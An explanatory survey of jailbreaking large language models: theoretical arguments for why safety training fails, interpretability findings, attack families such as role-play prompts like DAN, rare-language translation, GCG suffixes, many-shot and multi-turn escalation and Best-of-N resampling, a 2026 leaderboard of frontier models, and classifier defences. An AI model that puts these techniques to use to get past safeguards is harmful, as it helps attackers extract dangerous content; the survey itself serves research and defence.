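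The theorem's weakest premise is that the bad writer stays bad whatever the prompt. If a model has a good chance of returning to a refusal after every harmful sentence, harmful passages become less and less likely as they get longer, and the mixture can't contain a persistently bad writer of fixed weight. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a model. It proves that jailbreaks must exist for models with a persistently bad writer in the mixture, but experiments have to determine whether a given model has one.

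Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. Their argument has three main premises:

1. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only how likely each one is.
2. After safety training, the model still gives meaningful answers, and the harmful ones remain possible.
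3. By changing the query, an attacker can move the answer probabilities up to a distance ε towards harm.

An attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold, which can be low because an attacker can try again. Su and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a model that can be jailbroken is at least

1 − c · (1 − Φ)

Φ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the attacker's reach and with the ratio of harmful answers to safe ones. Su and colleagues expect it to be near 1, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. The factor c measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region the attacker can't reach. If Φ is 0.999 and c is 1, the chance is at least 99.9%. If c is 1,000, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. So the theorem, which Su and colleagues titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", holds only if safety training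 hasn't already worked very well.

They support the second premise by pointing to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model that can give harmful answers. To fix this, they compare the policy's answer to a harmful prompt with the reference model's answers to a safer version of that prompt. In the worked example, if this cut the reference model's probability of a harmful answer from 20% to 2%, the final probability at a gap of 1 would fall from 8.4% to about 0.7%. The measured gains were smaller. Average attack success fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, while a helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

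A newer argument, in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026), concerns small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the network. These changes push a model from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. Chen, Liu and Cao prove that removing every such change would put demands on the same parts of the network that produce helpful answers, so safety and usefulness may conflict. The proof depends on assumptions about how smoothly the network behaves and which of its parts must be involved. It also concerns small numerical changes, which may not correspond to any text a user could type.

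Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, derives limits from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any checker of proofs misses some truths. This is the most general of the arguments and the least useful to a developer, because even if every safeguard has a gap, it might be one that nobody could find or exploit.

### Safety training that acts on the first words

A more specific explanation is that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the original models, looking at the probability each gave to every token in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

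The first words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The original Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. Starting its answers with an apology and the beginning of a refusal cut that to 2.1%. The safety-trained model refused every request when it wrote the whole answer itself, but gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

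RLHF encourages a model to learn refusal only at the start of an answer, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing just its first token. The model then opens with a refusal nearly every time, so it almost never produces a harmful opening during training and receives no penalty for continuing one with harmful text. Human-written examples don't help either, since people don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

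Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add another reason. Once a refusal has begun, even the original model can predict the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens provide little training signal. Their proof assumes that the model predicts these tokens with near certainty, but the models they measured gave the exact next token a probability of only about 0.5. They regard this result as support for a weaker version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that the training signal weakens along the answer, but attributes this to early tokens' influence on all later ones.

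Shallow safety training comes from how developers train models, not from the RLHF objective itself. Suppose that after a harmful opening the reference model turns back to a refusal once in a thousand times, and that turning back scores 8 points higher than continuing. With β at 1, the ideal policy would turn back about 75% of the time. The fault Qi and colleagues found therefore makes some jailbreaks possible but not inevitable.

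Further training can make a model less likely to continue a harmful answer that has already been started for it. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and then changed to a refusal. The training also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. When an attacker supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, attack success fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model's win rate on ordinary tasks fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

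Lyu and colleagues found that protecting the opening of a response isn't enough to prevent harmful output. When they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, the model could continue it, even after many tokens of refusing. This attack requires the ability to insert text into the model's answer, which ordinary chat users don't have.

### Evidence from inside the models

*HARC* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B have one pattern of internal activity for recognising harm and a partly separate one for refusing. Similar structures appeared in five model families. A jailbreak might therefore stop a model from refusing even though the model still recognises that the request is harmful. *SpecCloak* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found such cases, including role-play prompts that weaken the step from recognising harm to refusing. In *The Safety Relay in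 Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), changing certain internal states changed whether the model complied, which supports a causal link between those states and compliance.

A model can also recognise a harmful request too late. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic traced a case in which a prompt disguised a dangerous word. The model didn't recognise the request as harmful until it had written the word itself, and it finished its sentence before refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal recognition of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer goes on, even if the model never acts on it.

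An attacker who supplies the opening of the answer can't change how the model processed the request, because that processing happens first. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) locates the failure to refuse in an early part of the answer. The evidence doesn't settle whether the supplied words suppress the refusal or the model just continues them.

These findings are hard to turn into a general explanation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that restored refusal in a Llama chat model with about six internal changes per jailbreak. But the method selects the changes separately for each request, because different jailbreaks may work through different concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers took four successful attacks and switched off the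 three internal features each had activated most, but the model still gave harmful answers every time. A feature that is active during a jailbreak may do little to cause it. Most of this work uses small open models, and all of it explains attacks that researchers already had, so it can't show that every model must be vulnerable.

### A combined attack on a newer model

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had more safety training than the models of 2023. Besides using RLHF, OpenAI trained it to rank instructions by their source and to reason about whether a request is safe before answering. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested whether three jailbreak techniques that the model mostly resists would work in combination. One presented harmful text as a bad example for teaching, another gave the model an expert role, and the third made it rate its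 own answer. The success rate was 14.3% for the teaching format alone and 71.4% for all three techniques together.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they count the areas in which an attack succeeded, not individual prompts. Shida and colleagues used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven areas such as malware and fraud, and the rise is from one area in seven to five in seven. The teaching format and self-rating together did as well without the expert role as with it, but the paper does not report results for the expert role alone or self-rating alone.

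Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, with each extra task leaving the model less capacity for judging safety, but they didn't measure this. The teaching format may instead have made harmful text look acceptable, which would be a case of competing objectives. They also argue that reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more or less likely, so the ability to give harmful answers survives training. That fits the RLHF formula but, like the formula, doesn't show that any prompt will bring the ability out, and the ability is dangerous only if one does.

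The experiment shows that one small, recent model failed on combinations it hadn't learned to refuse, much as GPT-4 had in 2023. Because the experiment tested only that model and didn't try retraining it, the "limits" in the paper's title are a hypothesis.

### Broader training and reasoning before the answer

One reply is that developers should train on a wider range of cases. Qi and colleagues' results support this, as do those of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which introduced safety training in stages. Across three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard training did, and the effect lasted well into the answer. Lyu and colleagues propose searching for the points in an answer where a model is most likely to continue harmfully, and training it to recover from them. *HARC* addresses the internal cause by training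 a model to refuse more reliably when it recognises harm.

Developers have difficulty training a model against every kind of attack. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. Other attacks still worked on all 32 requests. Attackers can also combine techniques in far more ways than a developer can include in a training set.

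Models that reason before answering may not need safety training to cover as many kinds of request. Wei and colleagues argued that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a model works out what a request means before applying its policy to that meaning, its ability to read a cipher also lets it recognise a harmful request written in one. Safety could then improve along with ability, and mismatched generalization would matter less.

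*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some evidence that having a model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before replying changes where safety training acts. The effect of training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, whereas in an ordinary model it would fall on the first words of the reply. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, although training had also made the reply itself harder to corrupt.

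Shida and colleagues are sceptical, because a model's capacity for reasoning is limited and an attacker can use it up with other work. The model they attacked reasoned about safety and still failed, but they didn't vary how much it reasoned, so they can't tell whether more reasoning would have helped. The *ShallowDefend* result suggests a different weakness. If a model acts on its own assessment, its safety depends on how accurate that assessment is, and an attacker can try to mislead the model in the same prompt that contains the request.

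## The main kinds of published jailbreak and what they achieved

Most published jailbreaks belong to a few families, each exploiting a different weakness in how developers train models. The best-known examples date from 2023 and 2024, and their main results come from models that companies have since replaced. Developers have blocked many of the original prompts, but the techniques have lasted longer because attackers can reword the prompts and combine techniques. In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI found that combinations of known techniques still worked reliably on two of four leading models.

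### Role-play and false authority

Many early jailbreaks were prompts that users wrote by hand and shared online. In a role-play prompt, the user asks the model to answer as a character who ignores the rules. A prompt based on false authority tells the model that its restrictions don't apply, perhaps because someone in charge has lifted them. One well-known prompt, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), did both. According to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), it cast the model as an uncensored alter ego and declared that this character operated outside the normal guidelines. Such prompts rely on competing objectives, since the model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.

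Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested AIM, a role-play prompt that was then the most popular on a jailbreak-sharing site. They used it with 520 harmful requests on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model engaged with 55.8% of the requests, compared with 1.0% when the researchers sent them unmodified.

Techniques that Wei and colleagues had tried on GPT-4 worked much less often in this test. Asking for an enthusiastic opening worked on 2.5% of requests, down from 22%, and forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 11.9%, down from 25%. The two studies used different requests, but Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against some known attacks.

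A prompt like DAN is easy to stop once it is public. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) points out that such prompts often contain openly malicious text that a filter can recognise. Attackers have responded by automating the rewording of their prompts. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes a method in which one model rewrites a harmful request to make it more convincing, using a list of persuasion techniques.

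New jailbreaks still appear. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, published in August 2026 by F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, describes one called "Morality Dilemma". The jailbreak gives the model a corrupted ethical rule and asks it to reason from it. This looks like an attempt to exploit the reasoning that newer models do before they answer.

### Encodings and rare languages

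Encoded requests exploit mismatched generalization, the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered. Base64 encoding worked on about a third of the requests that Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4, but on only 0.2% of those that Yong and colleagues sent later.

Requests in rare languages still got past GPT-4's safeguards. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put their 520 requests into twelve languages and to turn GPT-4's answers back into English. The success rate was 53.1% in Zulu and 43.1% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried four rare languages and needed only one to work would have succeeded on 79% of requests. With four widely used languages, including Mandarin and Arabic, the figure was 11%.

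The 79% became the headline result, but it isn't comparable with the 55.8% for the role-play prompt because it allows four tries per request. Translating requests into Zulu alone did about as well as role-play. The answers were also less useful than those from role-play, which gave more detailed instructions. GPT-4 sometimes misunderstood the translated request or just translated it back, and two-thirds of its replies to requests in Hmong were too unclear to classify.

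Translating a harmful request now achieves little on its own. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83.5% of requests in Kiswahili in a test by other researchers. Only 47 requests in the new test passed a check on translation quality, so DeepSeek's 17.4% represents about eight requests. Even with so few requests, a fall this large is hard to explain by chance.

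Attackers who still rely on encoding have moved to more elaborate ciphers, which make the model less capable. Across the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, those that added more text to the prompt generally reduced the model's ability more. Most of the 28 also rarely got past Anthropic's biology classifier.

### Suffixes found by automated search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had a program write the jailbreak. The program adds a string of tokens, the suffix, to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing it until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In mathematical terms, it tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

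L = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

Testing every possible change would take far too long, so the program uses the model's gradients, which estimate how much each change would reduce L, to pick out promising ones. It tests a sample of these, keeps the best and repeats the process. This method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), is the attack that Qi and colleagues later used to test their deeper safety training. It is designed only to produce the opening words, where safety training mostly acts.

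A suffix can also work on requests that weren't used to find it. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, then tried it on 100 new ones, and it worked on 84% of them.

The search needs access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Zou and colleagues therefore searched on open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each model answered, counting a success if any of the suffixes worked:

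| Model | Request alone | With any suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

A single suffix did less well, reaching at most 34.5% on GPT-4. PaLM 2's figure also favours the attacker, because the researchers checked eight answers from it each time. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. The almost complete failure on Claude 2 fits this explanation, though it could equally reflect better safety training. Running the search for longer sometimes made a suffix transfer less well, apparently because it became too closely fitted to the open models.

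Later attackers still use automated search but no longer need the target's weights. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, works without access to the system's internals. Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 different pieces of text from one run of it.

### Long prompts full of fabricated examples

During 2023, the amount of text a model could read at once grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as much as several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that this created a new weakness. Each prompt contained a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The real request came at the end, and the model continued the pattern by answering it.

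The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On Claude 2.0, it failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On another test, made up of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

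average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is to begin with, α is how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K limits how likely the answer can become. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, using four times as many examples halves the left-hand side. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the harmful answer would rise to 1 in 100, and using four times as many examples again would raise it to 1 in 10.

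The formula also shows why more of the same safety training was a weak defence. Reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, which corresponds to a larger C, but it didn't reduce α. In the example above, doubling C would only force the attacker to use four times as many examples. Training the model specifically to refuse these prompts also failed when the prompts were long enough. In-context learning on harmless tasks follows similar curves, so weakening it might make the model less useful.

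An attacker can elicit dangerous information without having examples of it. When Anil and colleagues tried to elicit deceptive content, examples of discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of examples from several other areas of misuse worked about as well as examples of deception. Larger models also needed fewer examples, presumably because they learn faster from context.

Defences outside the model did better. In Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), classifying and modifying the prompt before the model receives it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. The basic attack also needs developer access to the model, since the ordinary chat products discussed in the paper don't let users insert invented past replies.

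Later results on open models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025), which introduced a refined version of the attack, achieved a success rate above 60% on the same model with 64 examples, but found that adding examples sometimes made the attack less effective. One possible reason is that developers had trained the newer models on fake conversations of a particular length.

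### Gradual escalation over several turns

A user can also spread a harmful request over a conversation. In Crescendo, a version of this attack named by Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, the user starts with a harmless question about a related subject. With each later message, the user moves slightly closer to the harmful request, usually by referring to what the model has just written. No single message has to look harmful, so a filter that checks only the latest message has little to detect.

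In April 2024 Russinovich and colleagues reported trying this by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. With ten tasks per model, they succeeded in 69 of 70 cases. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because they allowed up to four attempts per task and usually edited and resent a message when a model refused it. Some tasks were also mild, such as writing a profane rant about inflation, and only two of the ten concerned making weapons or drugs. In two of the 69 successes, Google's filter blocked the finished text, but the researchers counted them because the model had written it.

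*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why Crescendo works. When a model received only the last message of a Crescendo conversation, its internal activity formed a distinct cluster. When it also received earlier messages, its activity moved towards the pattern for harmless requests. At each step the model seems to represent the conversation as harmless, even when its response is harmful. This would also explain why Crescendo got past circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The defence had been effective against single harmful prompts, which produce a different internal pattern.

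Escalation has lost much less of its effectiveness than translation. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection of 537 in which people had jailbroken other models, and sent the same messages to their seven models. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave harmful answers in 52.7% of the conversations and GPT-4o-mini in 83.6%. Using attacks that had already worked made success more likely, but the messages were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the new model's replies.

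The researchers then asked people to hold the conversations themselves and adapt as they went. The average success rate across five languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Part of that rise may come from the choice of models, since people attacked only three of the seven models, while the figures for the scripted attacks appear to average all seven. None of the seven is a current flagship model. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to take the conversation's history into account, because an attacker can spread the harmful intent across many messages.

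### Mass resampling

Models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can keep trying. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack of that name, which alters each attempt slightly, for example with random capital letters. With 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once without changes had worked on 0.6% for Sonnet and none for Gemini.

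Most successes came much sooner. Trying 100 versions of each request succeeded for 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% of requests to GPT-4o. The whole GPT-4o run cost $9.

Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand to remove false successes, but their standard was lenient. They counted any answer with relevant information as a success, even if the answer was incomplete.

The random changes matter more than the repetition. Over 500 attempts, varied requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as identical ones, depending on the model. But a successful version isn't a dependable jailbreak, because it worked only about 20% of the time when sent again.

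Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate to another power law, in which N is the number of attempts and a and b depend on the model:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of about 0.28, which gives a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the results of runs up to ten times as long. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

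Predictions much further ahead are doubtful. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. Requests differ in how easily they succeed, and averaging over them can produce a curve that looks like a power law. The paper also attributes an apparent change in the curve at very large N to the limited number of requests in the tests. If so, forecasts could differ between test sets, depending on how many requests in each rarely succeed.

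Combining resampling with other attacks can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with resampling alone, but 274 when they added fabricated examples to the prompt.

### How four leading models did in July 2026

Published attacks are hard to compare because each study used its own models, requests and definition of success. FAR.AI tried to solve this by running the same attacks on every model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks of four kinds:

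- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example by placing it inside a story or an unfinished document.
- 21 augmentations make the model likelier to comply, for example with a persona, a claim of authority or a few fabricated exchanges.
- 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

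Most of the blocks came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers usually wrote new versions because they expected companies to have defended against the originals. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 new ones, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

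| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. On Grok 4.5, more than three-quarters of the tester's combinations worked in at least one domain. The tester didn't design them for any particular model, and they mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found. Newer versions aren't always safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3, although the newer model did better on biology.

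The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. For Grok and Gemini, they are the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, many of which were variations on one another. A second estimate, which allows for this overlap and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. FAR.AI claimed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain, but in its own tests, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

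Biology was the exception for Gemini too, since random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four models. It is also the domain where all four companies' systems blocked most of the unmodified requests before the model began to answer. Google's system blocked nearly all the biology requests to Gemini and almost none of the others, which suggests that much of Gemini's resistance in biology came from separate filters. Anthropic's system blocked every unmodified request to Fable 5 in all five domains, so the test provides little evidence of how well Fable 5's own training would have held up. OpenAI's system let through most of the chemistry requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model gave no harmful answer to them. Timm and colleagues don't report how often the filters blocked requests that included a jailbreak.

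### Why finding none doesn't mean there are none

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target, including GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The follow-up messages were fixed in advance, so the test also excluded attackers who escalate by reacting to each reply. It covered only chat, not tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

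Even among fixed attacks, the sample was tiny. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random ones would still miss them all about 5% of the time. There are more than 100 million combinations, so the random search leaves open the possibility that as many as 300,000 work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure of all 500 expert-guided combinations makes such a high number less plausible, but it doesn't show that none would work.

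The automated graders were also more likely to miss a real jailbreak than to flag a harmless answer. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fall short of the threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros, because the people checking also read 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after a second look, found no jailbreaks. They didn't check answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

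Testers with more time have usually managed to jailbreak the models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Davies reported that a UK AI Security Institute team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, though better safeguards had made this much harder. The institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 fits this pattern. FAR.AI describes its own leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

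### Models released since

F5 publishes a security score for new models, where a higher score means greater resistance to attack. In its August 2026 results, Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, the same positions they held in FAR.AI's results. F5 Labs' more recent *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 at 93.31, slightly above Claude Opus 5. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July.

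If those scores are comparable, Grok's safeguards improved greatly within a few months. That would support FAR.AI's view that developers could fix the weaknesses it found with defences that competitors already use. But F5 sells security products and devised the index, and a single score doesn't show whether universal jailbreaks remain.

A successful jailbreak could now do more damage than before. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. The model can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI acknowledged that this requires stronger safeguards.

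## Classifiers placed around the model

Claude Fable 5, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, combines training with classifiers that screen requests and answers. These classifiers can stop an exchange even if the model would continue it. Anthropic published the method behind such filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025.

Like constitutional AI, Constitutional Classifiers start from a written list of rules that a model uses to produce training data. Constitutional AI uses that data to train the assistant to answer differently, while Constitutional Classifiers use it to train other models to tell forbidden text from permitted text and do not change the assistant's training. A classifier's constitution lists forbidden and permitted topics, unlike constitutional AI's principles, which describe good behaviour in general.

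### From written rules to a working filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first wrote a constitution, or set of rules. Its rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing or dispersing certain chemicals. The constitution also lists harmless subjects, such as school chemistry and common medicines, because a filter trained only on forbidden topics tends to block too much.

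A model trained to be helpful but not harmless then wrote requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers removed accidental refusals and made more examples by translating, rewording and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. To show the filters normal use, they included ordinary harmless text collected from contractors.

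Sharma and colleagues used this material to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's request. After each token of the assistant's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but some harmful text may reach them before the system stops it. In an automated test, this happened in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

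### Testing the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model graded each answer by counting how many key points it shared with answers from a model without safety training. An answer with at least half the usual score counted as a success.

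The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine reports succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as those from the model without safety training, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than the filter, by earning points for long or general answers that gave little dangerous help.

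The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted topics and tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its training to protect it, and under 5% of the time with the filters added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

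Even an imperfect filter could greatly hinder an attacker who needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time with full information and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that the filters let full information through 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, so the average success rate per step is 77%. The chance of completing every step then falls from about 60% to 7% for a ten-step process, and from about 8% to two in a million for a fifty-step one. But the model assumes that steps are independent and that one failure ends the project, whereas a real attacker could notice a mistake and ask again.

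### What changed in January 2026

The first filters judged requests and answers separately, so a harmless-looking answer could pass even if the request made its harmful meaning clear. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a small classifier that needed less compute to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

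In the final version, the first check is a probe, which reads the assistant's own activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and z the harmfulness score. The assistant has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

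Training the probe was harder, because each label covers a whole exchange and a harmful answer can begin with harmless text. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat innocent openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray word couldn't trigger the filter, and gave the averaged score at position t this weight in training:

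weight at t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

The sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ at 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

The finished system sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the exchange classifier and combines that classifier's score with the probe's, which gets 55% of the weight. The probe and the classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the versions. A serious jailbreak is one that got at least half the usual detail on six or more of eight questions.

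| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system needs about 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports 87% fewer refusals of harmless queries, but that figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the rebuilt first generation, and both intermediate versions refused slightly fewer harmless queries than the final one.

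The evidence for greater resistance is weaker because it rests on very few successful attacks. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also used different questions, rewards and assistants. But all three later versions had lower rates than the first, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

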